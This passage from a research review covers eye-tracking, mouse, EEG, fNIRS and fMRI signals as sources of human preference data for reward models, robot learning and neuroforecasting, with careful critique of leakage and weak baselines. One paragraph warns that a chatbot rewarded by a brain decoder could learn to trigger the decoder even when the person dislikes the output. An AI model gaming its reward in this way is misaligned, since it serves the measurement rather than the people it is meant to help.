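Gaze may be more useful for showing how sure someone is, which a single choice does not reveal. The number of times people's gaze switched between the images identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always giving the more common answer. A developer could give less weight to choices with a lot of switching, though Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test whether this produces a better reward model. They also did not compare gaze with a model given only the images, so some of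 the 68% may reflect one image being better.

### Gaze in reward models for text

Looking at something longer doesn't always indicate a preference for it. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people reading chatbot answers from OASST1, a public collection of rated conversations. The readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, perhaps because clumsy writing takes longer to understand. But these preference labels came from OASST1, not from the 24 readers.

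Most studies of gaze in reward models do not record new readers' eye movements. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which uses a model trained on eye movements from ordinary reading to predict how long a reader would look at each word of a chatbot's answer. A small network converts these predictions into the same format as the reward model's internal representation of the text, and the system either joins the two end to end or sums them. The reward model then trains on pairwise comparisons as usual.

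Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method to reflect the fact that readers take in some of the text around the point they are looking at. In English they see about 3 to 4 letters to the left and 14 to 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, giving a neighbour *d* places away a weight proportional to

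e<sup>−d² / (2σ²)</sup>

with separate values of σ for left and right, which the system learns during training. In their most accurate set-up on OASST1, these averaged 0.80 and 3.47. A neighbour three places to the right then gets 69% of the weight of the central word, while one three places to the left gets less than 0.1%.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used real behaviour instead in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They tracked 59 online workers through ordinary webcams and recorded their mouse movements while the workers questioned chatbots about topics of their choice and compared 695 pairs of answers.

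| Reward model | Test data | Source of gaze | Accuracy on text alone | Accuracy with gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GazeReward, from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | OASST1 | Predicted from the text | About 66% | 70–71.5% |
| GazeReward | HelpSteer2, another public collection | Predicted from the text | 53–55% | 59–62% |
| Lee and colleagues | OASST1 | Predicted, then spread over neighbours | Not tested | 71–75% |
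| Chang and colleagues | Their own 695 pairs | Webcams | 55% | 61% |

The GazeReward figures are for the best version of each language model. On OASST1, a gain of five percentage points is about 21 of the 416 test pairs. Lee and colleagues compared their method only with the earlier gaze method, which scored 68–70% when they ran it.

Predicted gaze can't contain information about what a particular reader liked, because the system computes it from the text. It probably helps by giving the reward model some information about how people read, which the model would otherwise have to learn from a few thousand comparisons. If so, the benefit may shrink with more training data, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not test larger datasets. Replacing the predicted reading times with shuffled ones would help check that the gain doesn't come merely from the extra components. Lee and colleagues found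 that spreading reading time equally in both directions worked nearly as well as the lopsided spread that resembles human vision (74.2% against 74.8%), so the resemblance may not matter much.

The webcam study is better evidence that behaviour helps predict preferences beyond what the text can. The answers came from capable chatbots and the topics were unfamiliar to the workers, so predictions from text alone were little better than guessing. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, predicted only 53% of the choices. Adding mouse features raised accuracy to 63%, and adding both mouse and gaze features raised it to 64%. But Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all 695 pairs, including those used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. With all features included, the combined model scored 61%.

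Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models to favour the answers that each reward model rated higher, and had GPT-4.1 mini grade the results from 1 to 10. Training with the mouse-based reward model raised the average grade by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for text alone and 0.11 for gaze. Combining mouse and gaze raised it by only 0.19, less than the mouse alone. They suspect that the model had fitted noise in the webcam data. The mouse data is also limited, since much of its value seems to come from people having to scroll through long answers.

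A reward model that requires real gaze can't score an answer until somebody has read it. This is also impractical for RLHF, which needs scores for huge numbers of new answers. Predicted gaze avoids this problem.

### The comparison with content alone

A model that sees only the image can already be hard to improve on. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict people's ratings of pictures from three standard collections. The predictions correlated with average human ratings at above 0.84 for pleasantness, but only at 0.44 to 0.52 for arousal. Skin conductance and pupil size would therefore mostly add information about arousal, which would not be enough to tell whether a particular person liked the picture.

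Bodily signals could still help predict private taste. Giving the models a rater's age, sex, country and mood as inputs made little difference to their predictions, so much individual variation remains to be explained. The right test would be to predict each person's ratings from the content and that person's earlier ratings, then add gaze, face, skin and heart data one at a time. None of the experiments above did this. The OASST-ETC recordings include both gaze and skin conductance, so they could support part of this test for text.

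The test would also have to keep training and test data separate. Leiva and colleagues warn that researchers often cut one recording into many segments and treat them as independent. If segments from the same person or song end up in both sets, a model can score well by recognising the person or song. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing on people whose data they had left out of training.

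Even a successful test might not lead to widespread use. Leiva and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bars systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, which could rule out reading the faces of paid annotators.

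## Can brain recordings show what a person likes?

Smiles and widened pupils are indirect signs of liking. Some researchers hope to measure liking more directly by recording brain activity while people judge what they see or hear.

In 2007, the neuroscientist Brian Knutson and colleagues used fMRI to scan people who were deciding whether to buy products. The more people liked a product, the more active their nucleus accumbens was. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex fell when the price was too high. Activity in both regions helped predict what people would buy. Many later studies have found that the medial prefrontal cortex becomes more active the more a person values an option, whether it is food, money or something from a shop.

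The medial prefrontal cortex may be the better place to look for a person's own tastes. PsyPost's account of the experiments by Genevsky and colleagues links the region to more reflective and individual thinking. Activity there did not consistently predict what larger groups would choose, which makes sense if it partly reflects what is specific to the person being scanned.

Most attempts to train AI on brain signals use EEG or fNIRS instead, even though neither can reliably measure activity in the nucleus accumbens. EEG researchers look for event-related potentials, which are small changes in voltage at a regular delay after an event. One, the P3, appears about a third of a second or more after a person notices something relevant or unusual. Error-related potentials appear when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. People produce these signals automatically, so a robot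 could in principle learn from them without anyone pressing a button.

### Activity is not proof of liking

Knutson's result runs from liking to activity: when people like a product, the nucleus accumbens tends to be more active. A preference model has to go the other way and infer liking from activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. How well that works depends on what else activates the region:

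P(likes it | active) = P(active | likes it) × P(likes it) / P(active)

Suppose Ana's nucleus accumbens responds to 80% of the songs she likes and 40% of the songs she doesn't, perhaps because she wants to hear how they end. If she likes half the songs she hears, a response means there is a 67% chance that she likes the song. If she likes only one song in ten, the chance is 18%, even though the two response rates are the same as before.

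Training a classifier on labelled recordings helps show what a person likes. If Ana rates 500 songs in a scanner, the classifier can learn how often each pattern of brain activity goes with a high rating. But if something else always accompanied liking in the training data, the classifier may detect that instead, and it will fail when one is present without the other.

### From electrodes to a preference score

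Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, built classifiers of this kind from EEG:

1. Thirty-one volunteers wore caps with 32 electrodes and watched computer-generated faces flash by at two per second. They made a mental note whenever they found one attractive. There were 240 faces, and each appeared six times over three blocks.
2. After each block, participants clicked on the faces they had found attractive. The number of blocks in which a person chose a face, from 0 to 3, became its rating.
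3. The researchers filtered the EEG and cut out a segment for each viewing, from 0.2 seconds before the face appeared to 0.9 seconds after. They subtracted the average voltage before the face from the rest, and threw away segments with blinks and similar interference, about 12% of the total.
4. They averaged the voltage at each electrode over 25 short periods, which turned each viewing into 32 × 25 = 800 numbers.
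5. They trained a separate classifier for each person. Given the 800 numbers from a new viewing, it estimated the probability of each rating, and the researchers combined these probabilities into a score between 0 and 1.

Averaged over everyone, the brain responses were larger for faces with higher ratings. About 0.3 seconds after a face appeared, the voltage at an electrode near the front of the head averaged 0.23 millionths of a volt for faces rated 0 and 1.22 for faces rated 3. The brain's ongoing activity is often tens of times larger than these voltages, so a difference that is clear in the average can be nearly invisible in the recording of a single viewing.

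It is less clear that the response reflects attraction. Participants were counting the attractive faces, and mental counting makes the P3 larger, as Davis and colleagues note. If participants had counted bearded faces instead, those faces would probably have produced the larger P3. The classifier may therefore detect whether a participant is counting a face, which matches attraction only because the instructions were to count attractive faces.

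The comparison with random guessing also makes the classifiers look better than they are. The better of two types had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.35, against 0.53 for random guesses. But Davis and colleagues balanced the data so that all four ratings were equally common, and on a scale of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, someone who always guessed 0.5 would have an error of only 0.37. The other type of classifier, a neural network, did worse than that, at 0.41. The better type's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 across people, so some people's ratings were much easier to predict than others'.

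### Combining people, and contradicting them

Davis and colleagues next put the predicted scores into a table with a row for each person and a column for each face. They hid some entries and used collaborative filtering to fill them in from people with similar scores. With 10% of entries hidden, the best version had an error of 0.29, close to that of the same method using people's clicks instead of their EEG. The EEG version also beat random guessing for the four people whose own neural networks had not.

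It could have succeeded with those four people by learning from everyone else which faces most people find attractive, since tastes overlap. It probably did not do so by getting more information from their own brain recordings. An obvious check is to predict a person's rating of each face from the average of other people's clicks, without EEG. Davis and colleagues do not report this comparison.

*Contradicted by the Brain* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022) makes a bolder claim from an experiment with the same design. Davis and colleagues looked at faces for which a participant had reported no preference. For about half of the 31 participants, a classifier could still distinguish brain responses to faces the group ranked high from responses to those it ranked low. They conclude that these participants' brain responses matched the group's preference and contradicted their own reports.

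Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the usual statistical threshold it would produce only one or two such people. But popular faces also look different from unpopular ones. They may be younger or smile more, and people's brains respond to such features whether or not they feel attracted. People can also recognise beauty that does not appeal to them. Eighteen participants preferred women, eight preferred men and five had no preference, so many saw faces that others would find attractive but they would not.

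The rating scale is also a problem, because a rating of 0 means only that the person never clicked on the face. It covers faces they nearly clicked on as well as faces they disliked. If popular faces were more often ones they nearly clicked on, the EEG would add detail to people's reports without contradicting them.

To establish a contradiction, researchers would have to show that the brain response predicts the person's later choices, such as picking the face over one she had rated higher, and predicts them better than the group's ranking alone. The cocaine users who favoured a button they had called worthless met the first condition. Without such evidence, the participants' own reports are the better guide to whom they find attractive.

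### When the test gives away the answer

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into the training data. EEG is especially prone to it because every recording is affected by how the cap sits, how much the electrodes have dried out and how tired the person is. These factors change slowly, so two segments from the same few minutes resemble each other whatever the person is thinking.

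Suppose Ana watches ten one-minute adverts and likes five of them. A researcher cuts her brain recording for each advert into 60 one-second segments and labels every segment with her verdict on that advert. The researcher then trains a classifier on a random four-fifths of the 600 segments and tests it on the rest, so both sets almost certainly contain segments from every advert. If the classifier can tell which recording a segment came from 90% of the time, it can give the verdict it learned for that recording. When it picks the wrong recording, it will still give the right verdict four times in nine by chance, so its overall accuracy will be 94%. Yet it has learned nothing about how liking appears in Ana's brain, and it would do no better than chance on an eleventh advert.

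Some papers in neuromarketing, the use of brain recordings to study reactions to products and adverts, report accuracies above 90%. Such a figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers divided their data. If they split it by segment, the accuracy could come entirely from leakage. Holding out whole adverts or products tests whether the classifier works on new items, and holding out whole people tests whether it works on new customers. High accuracy can also reflect the mix of answers. If people reject nine products in ten, a program that always predicts rejection is right 90% of the time.

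People's inconsistency is another reason for suspicion. If Ana gives the same yes-or-no answer 82% of the time when asked again, even perfect knowledge of her stable taste would predict a single answer only about 90% of the time. A model using EEG could exceed 90% by picking up her passing moods, but data leakage is a more likely explanation for such a score unless the researchers kept each recording entirely within either the training set or the test set.

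Long recordings pose a problem even with a clean split. Leiva and colleagues point out that each segment usually gets the label of the whole recording, though different parts may carry different information. For example, Ana may love the start of an advert but be bored by the end.

Data could also have leaked between the training and test sets in the face experiment. Davis and colleagues made 75 slightly shifted copies of each segment, and each person saw every face six times. They tested on one case left out of the training data, but do not specify whether a case was a single segment or every viewing of a face. If other viewings of the same face stayed in the training data, a classifier could have gained some accuracy by recognising the face.

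### Feedback for robots

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) uses fNIRS recordings from the foreheads of 25 people at Tufts University. Participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and a character in Flappy Bird. While they watched, the computer sometimes switched from good play to bad. Classifiers then used about five to seven seconds of signal to estimate how well it was performing.

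The table gives the range of F1 scores across the six combinations of task and role. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Whose data the test used | Good or not (chance 0.50) | Good, poor or worst (chance 0.33) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the training data | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

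The classifiers did no better than guessing on new people. Other models, which estimated the size of the agent's errors, explained roughly 80% of the variation for people in the training data. For new people, they explained 1% before calibration and 23% after, even in the condition where calibration helped most.

Brains differ, so some drop in scores for new people is normal. But the stretches of signal overlapped heavily, with a new one starting every second or two. If neighbouring stretches were divided between the training and test sets, leakage would have raised the scores for familiar people, and possibly the calibrated scores too.

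The labels also measured the agent's performance rather than the viewer's opinion of it. Participants said watching the lander and Flappy Bird was boring, so some may have had no opinion to detect.

The same laboratory then used the robot-arm recordings, from 21 people, to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) added the decoded signal to different parts of the learning process. The robot's success rate improved most when they used the signal to adjust its Q-values, which estimate how much reward will eventually follow from an action. Using the signal to choose which past experiences the robot should revisit helped a little, and using it to adjust the reward itself made almost no difference. The signal helped most when the robot received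 it at the start of training.

When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's outputs, the gains shrank, so the robot was evidently using those outputs. But the useful information may not have come from people's brains. The researchers had trained the classifiers on data from all the available participants, with labels for whether each action was good, and a classifier that had partly memorised the labels could have passed them on to the robot. Repeating the whole procedure with the brain recordings shuffled would test this. Santaniello and colleagues accept that the labels might not match what participants thought, and they did not compare the method with other kinds of human feedback.

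Error-related potentials have worked better on new people. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used EEG from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Kim trained a classifier on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each person. For most of them it was right 70–90% of the time. It turned each brain response into a reward:

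reward = 1 − P(the response signals an error)

Kim combined this with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions, then trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm trained without the EEG reward never succeeded, while one trained with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54%.

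A mediocre classifier can still be useful because random mistakes average out. If it gives a reward of 1 or 0 and is right 80% of the time, good moves earn 0.8 on average and bad moves 0.2, so the robot can tell them apart after enough attempts. Averaging would not correct a consistent mistake, such as treating a viewer's surprise at a clever move as a sign of error.

None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm, because Kim replayed their old recordings. Any such replay needs a rule for when to use a response to an error and when to use a normal one, so the rule determines which moves count as mistakes, without a viewer's judgment. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from feedback as noisy as EEG, but the robot did not learn what any of those people wanted.

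### Feedback on text and images

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, and paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones. A model had to pick the positive sentence in each pair. It was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% with the EEG added, and 75.4% with random noise in place of the EEG. The model was tested on new sentences, but with EEG from the same readers as in training.

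The relevant gain is the 3.6 points over text alone, because noise made the model worse. A stronger language model might not need the brain recordings, since the tone of a film review is usually clear from its words. Harada and Oseki then used the decoded choices to train a small language model to write positive reviews, and it did about as well as one trained on human ratings of the sentences. But "preferred" in this experiment meant "positive", so a reader who hated a film would still have counted as preferring the sentence that praised it.

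In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten participants 130 AI-generated images each, alongside the prompts, and had them press a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers dropped any image that a person judged differently when asked again immediately. They analysed the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up the brain activity that moves the hand.

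The best classifier was first trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings. It was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is still limited without calibration to each person. Dropping the inconsistent judgements probably also made the task easier by removing close calls.

They then built the classifier into a loop. A program generates an image, and the classifier estimates from the viewer's EEG whether she is satisfied. If she isn't, a language model examines the image and rewrites the prompt, and the program generates another image, up to five times. With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of images that satisfied viewers rose from 65% to 92%.

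Most of that improvement may have nothing to do with the EEG. The language model had instructions to fix whatever did not match the prompt, such as the wrong number of ice cubes, so extra attempts would probably have helped without it. Zhang and colleagues compared the loop only with the first image. To measure the EEG's effect, they would need to compare the loop with a version that always makes five attempts, or one in which the language model decides when to stop.

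The system is for people who have difficulty speaking or moving, for example because of motor neurone disease. But all ten participants were healthy, and the researchers used their button presses to identify which two seconds to analyse. Someone who can't press a button would need another way to mark the moment of judgement.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) most directly tests whether EEG adds anything to a reward model. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from AI systems that handle both images and text, while EEG caps recorded their brain activity. The recordings carried information about preference, more clearly for people's own labels than for AI-generated ones, and consistently outperformed random noise. But combining them with existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone. Either the reward models already captured most of what the EEG revealed, or noise in the recordings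 cancelled out the new information.

### Should AI learn from brains?

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training large AI models on brain data as well as on text and ratings. Everything people write, say or choose starts in their brains, but only part of their brain activity shows in their actions. Brain recordings could therefore contain information about human values that ratings leave out. Because recordings are scarce and expensive, Donoso would reserve them for the most valuable steps in training. One proposal, "reinforcement learning from human brain", would use them at the stage where developers now use RLHF. Another would use them to guide a model's step-by-step reasoning. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

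The proposal to infer preferences from brain recordings is most convincing where ratings are hard to get. Some people can't speak or press buttons, and scoring every movement of a robot arm would be tedious.

The extra information in a brain recording may have little to do with values, because recordings also reflect drowsiness, hunger and the fit of the electrode cap. Donoso's argument shows that recordings could contain useful information, but the result from *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* suggests that current methods don't extract enough of it to help.

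People also choose which impulses to act on. If Ana craves another hour of scrolling but puts her phone away, an AI system trained on the craving would learn to tempt her. A brain recording might also pick up her decision to stop, but researchers would need a reverse inference to tell that signal from the craving.

Training a chatbot on reward from a brain decoder would create a further risk. The chatbot could learn to produce whatever triggers the decoder, even if the person dislikes it, just as it can learn to exploit flaws in an ordinary reward model. A decoder that is wrong a fifth of the time, and more often with new people, would make many errors that the chatbot could exploit.

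Brain recordings are also slow to collect. Zhang and colleagues' participants gave 130 judgements in a session of about an hour and a half. At that rate, collecting one judgement for each training pair in HH-RLHF would take more than 1,200 sessions. Anyone able to press a button can provide the same label that way, without wearing a recording cap.

### Consent and the law

Consenting to a brain recording is harder than consenting to a survey, because nobody knows what the recording will later reveal. Davis and colleagues warn that EEG can identify individuals and expose some disorders. Donoso sees an advantage in the fact that future discoveries could let researchers extract new signals from existing recordings, but someone who agreed to share her opinion of some images has not agreed to that. Legal protection is patchy. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and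 information derived from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work could cover paid annotators who wear EEG caps, but not customers who wear them at home. Leiva and colleagues want rules that limit the use of neural data to purposes the person has explicitly agreed to. Under such rules, a company would have to ask its participants for consent again each time it learned to decode something new.

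## Can brain scans of a few people forecast what the public will choose?

A film company choosing between two trailers needs to know which one most people will like, not which one any particular viewer likes. Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a small group to forecast what a larger public will choose. This largely avoids the problem of reverse inference, because the forecaster only has to show that brain activity rises and falls with later sales, not work out what the people in the scanner were feeling.

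Some neuroscientists make the stronger claim that a group's brain activity can forecast the public's choices better than the group's own choices can. This is surprising, since the group's choices come from the same brains.

Genevsky and colleagues explained this in 2025 by dividing a decision into steps. First comes a quick emotional response, with excitement showing up in the nucleus accumbens and unpleasant arousal in the anterior insula. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines that response with memories, circumstances and thoughts about the future, and the result moves the person to act or hold back. If the emotional response is similar in most people and the later considerations differ, early brain activity will mostly reflect shared value, while the final choice will also reflect a lot of personal value.

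Suppose 30 students watch a trailer for a documentary about retirement. They find it exciting, but most decide not to pay for the film because they are short of money. Their initial excitement might be a better guide than their choices to whether older people with savings will pay for it.

### From songs to crowdfunding

In 2012, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported an early success. They had scanned teenagers listening to songs by little-known artists, then added up each song's sales over the next three years. Sales correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but not with the teenagers' ratings of the songs.

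Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, compared brain activity with choices. They gave 30 people $5 each and showed them 36 documentary projects that had just appeared on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for projects in advance. In the scanner, each person saw a picture and a short description of each project, then decided whether to fund it. One decision, picked at random, counted for real.

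At that point nobody knew which projects would reach their targets. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 had. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex had both predicted which projects each person would fund, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which ones succeeded on the website. The participants' own choices did not forecast success. The researchers found the same pattern with 32 more people and 36 projects, of which 14 succeeded.

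### Old scans, new public

For the 2025 study, Genevsky and colleagues used existing brain scans to forecast the choices of newly recruited people, so only the choices were new data. One set of scans came from 37 people judging 36 crowdfunding projects, and the other from 40 people watching 32 YouTube videos. After excluding people who had moved too much or had not given full demographic details, they analysed 32 people in the crowdfunding group and 33 in the video group. The crowdfunding group seems to be the one from the 2017 repeat, since both had 32 usable scans, 17 women and an average age of 23.57.

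Those choices came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, where 2,956 people saw the 36 projects in random pairs and picked one from each. Another 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each video and said whether they wanted to continue. The researchers averaged brain activity over the first four seconds of each item, allowing for the delay in the blood response.

They also sorted the online participants by how closely each matched the scanned group in age, sex, education, employment and similar characteristics, and compared the closest quarter with the most distant quarter. The table shows how much of the variation in the items' online popularity each source of data explained.

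| Online group | Scanned group's choices | Scanned group's brain activity | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 9.9% | 25.2% | 31.1% |
| Crowdfunding, closest match | 19.4% | 20.9% | 35.6% |
| Crowdfunding, poorest match | 7.6% | 23.1% | 27.3% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| Videos, closest match | 0.4% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Videos, poorest match | 3.6% | 22.6% | 27.2% |

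The brain column has a small built-in advantage. It uses two measures, one for the nucleus accumbens and one for the medial prefrontal cortex, while the choices are a single measure, and adding a measure never lowers the variation explained. But the published coefficients imply that the nucleus accumbens alone would explain about 22% for crowdfunding and 19% for videos, so most of the gap is real in these data. The medial prefrontal cortex contributed nothing reliable. (The text and the table disagree about how strong the video result is, with a *t* value of 4.09 in one and about 2.8 in the other, but either would be statistically significant.)

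In the crowdfunding study, the scanned group's choices predicted the choices of people like themselves much better than those of people unlike them, while their brain data predicted both about equally well. Genevsky and colleagues found that, over the two studies together, the decline for choices was statistically significant and the change for the nucleus accumbens data was not. The video study adds little to this finding, because the group's choices explained almost nothing there even for the most similar people, and the relationship was slightly negative for the least similar.

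In the crowdfunding rows, the choices of the most closely matched group forecast about as well as their brain activity. A company may therefore get most of the benefit of a scanner, at lower cost, by recruiting people who resemble its customers.

### Why 36 projects matter more than 2,956 people

The online samples are large, but the analysis gives each project or video only one popularity score, so it has 36 data points for crowdfunding and 32 for videos. Adding another 3,000 online participants would make these scores more precise, but would not show how well the forecast works on other projects or videos.

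The coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.46 between activity in the nucleus accumbens and the popularity of the projects. With 36 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.69, so the activity could explain anywhere from 3% to 47% of the variation in popularity. If 360 projects had produced the same correlation, that range would be 14% to 29%. For the videos, the range is 1% to 46%.

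The crowdfunding study also does not clearly show that brain activity forecast better than behaviour. The brain result was statistically significant and the result for choices narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.062), but the two estimates overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The gap between brain and behaviour is wider for the videos.

Genevsky and colleagues call their forecasts "out of sample" because the people online were not the people in the scanner. But they calculated how much variation their equations explained using the same projects they had fitted the equations to. A company would want to fit the equation to old projects and then forecast new ones, which usually explains less of the variation.

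The online participants' preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the real crowdfunding results and 0.24 with real viewing on YouTube, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Forecasting what people on Mechanical Turk say they prefer may therefore be quite different from forecasting sales. The 2017 study is better evidence on whether brain scans can forecast real choices because it forecast actual funding.

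### What "20 to 25 people" means

To find out how many people they needed to scan, Genevsky and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of each size from their participants and repeated the forecast with each group. The median *p* value for the nucleus accumbens fell below 0.05 once the groups had 14 people for crowdfunding and 23 for videos. They concluded that 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough in these two markets.

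A median below 0.05 means only about half the groups of that size gave a significant result, so a company scanning 14 people would have had roughly even odds of missing the effect. More importantly, every simulated group judged the same 36 projects or 32 videos, and the full sample had already produced a positive result. The analysis shows that scanning many more people would have changed the answer little for these items, but it can't show that 25 people are enough for a different set.

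The need for a group at all follows from how little any two people's responses agree. The theory predicts more agreement in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex, and Genevsky and colleagues report figures of 0.44 against 0.27 for the projects and 0.41 against 0.20 for the videos. They did not test whether the two regions differ by more than chance. These figures also seem to describe the reliability of the whole group's average, because they nearly equal 1 − 1/*F*, where *F* is the statistic published beside each one. On that reading, the agreement between two individuals is much lower. For the nucleus accumbens in the crowdfunding study, *F* was 1.82 and the number of people, *k*, was 32, so the agreement would be

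(F − 1) / (F + k − 1) = 0.82 / 32.82 = 0.025

People would then share emotional responses only weakly. Each scan would contain a faint common signal obscured by personal differences and measurement noise, and averaging over dozens of people would make that signal detectable.

### Sixteen datasets together

Pooling studies is the best way around the shortage of items. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, reanalysed raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 people, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals, film trailers and adverts. They compared brain activity with what the scanned people said about each message and with how a larger public responded, for example by clicking, donating or watching.

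In *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*, Dolan (2026) reports that brain activity related to reward and to thinking about other people was associated with more effective messages, both for the scanned people and for the public. The brain data also added information about the public's response beyond what the scanned people had said. But the effect for the public was small, at an estimated Cohen's *d* of 0.22. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, which explains roughly 1% of the variation.

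The mega-analysis figure of 1% may be compatible with the 22% for crowdfunding projects. If the 1% refers to single trials, it describes how well one person's response to one message forecasts the public. By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.46 for the average of 32 people would shrink to about 0.11 for one person. Averaging over a group could therefore turn a very weak signal into a moderately useful one, at least for some kinds of message. The researchers also told Dolan that the effect varied between domains, so a company could not assume the average effect would apply to its own product.

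The pooled results only partly fit the theory that early emotional responses are shared and individual judgements add personal considerations. *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that activity related to emotion tracked the public's response but did not predict the scanned people's own responses, which fits the theory. But Dolan reports that the network for thinking about other people, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex, also forecast the public's behaviour. Genevsky and colleagues had linked the medial prefrontal cortex to the personal part of a decision, which should not generalise.

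### Which part of the brain?

Other studies have found useful signals elsewhere in the brain. Doré, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity*, found that a pattern across the whole brain tracked how often the public shared health articles, beyond what single reward regions and people's own reports could explain. For television adverts, Rotterdam School of Management (2017) describes a study in which activity in regions involved in recognising objects and in complex thinking predicted how many people clicked through. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, anti-smoking banners that evoked stronger brain patterns of negative emotion and vividness got fewer clicks.

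The results differ again for stock prices. In 2021, Mirre Stallen, Nicholas Borg and Knutson scanned 34 people who were betting on the movements of real stocks. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the direction of the price, and activity in the anterior insula forecast when a trend would reverse. In a second experiment, with 39 other people and different stocks, insula activity again forecast reversals. In 2016, Simone Kühn and colleagues combined activity from several brain regions to forecast chocolate sales in shops. Chocolate sales depend on what many people want for themselves, but a stock price also depends on what traders expect one another to do, and worry may matter more for stock prices than excitement.

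Genevsky and colleagues suggest that each kind of market may draw on a different part of the decision process. Insurance, for instance, might depend more on the anterior insula because people buy it to avoid something bad. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who checks five unrelated regions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 23% chance of finding at least one. If a theory can explain a result in any region, the researcher should name the region before seeing the results. In the 2025 study, Genevsky and colleagues took their regions from earlier work, which makes a false positive less likely.

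Publication bias is harder to rule out. With 36 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, most studies of that size would miss this threshold, and all those that reached it would overstate the effect. Journals that prefer significant results would then make the effect look larger than it is. The mega-analysis reduces one problem by analysing every dataset in the same way, but all the datasets came from the researchers' own experiments, so it may not represent everything that neuroscientists have tried.

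The comparison with behaviour could also be fairer. Genevsky and colleagues compared forecasts based on the brain activity of about 30 people with forecasts based on the same people's yes-or-no decisions. A company with the budget for 30 scans could instead survey a much larger group chosen to resemble its customers, or use the sales of similar products. The brain data would have to improve on those forecasts to be worth paying for.

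### The 97% hit-song claim

In 2023, Sean Merritt, Kevin Gaffuri and Paul Zak reported that they could identify hit songs with 97% accuracy. Thirty-three people listened to 24 songs while wearing sensors that recorded their heartbeats, not their brain activity. A commercial system then converted the recordings into measures that the researchers described as neural. A simple statistical model using two of these measures was right 69% of the time.

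The 97% came from a second analysis, in which the researchers used the records of the 24 songs to generate thousands of artificial ones, then trained and tested a more complex model on those. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised this as data leakage, because the artificial songs in the training and test sets derived from the same 24 real ones.

The 97% figure is doubtful because a model tested once on each of 24 songs can score 96%, by getting 23 right, or 100%, but nothing in between. The 69% figure is more believable, but with so few songs it is only weak evidence that the method beats guessing.

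### Predicting the brain's response without a scanner

Neuroforecasting would be much cheaper if a computer could predict how people's brains would respond. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe a system from Meta called TRIBE v2 that does this for video, sound and text:

1. Three existing AI models turn the pictures, sounds and words into lists of numbers, twice a second.
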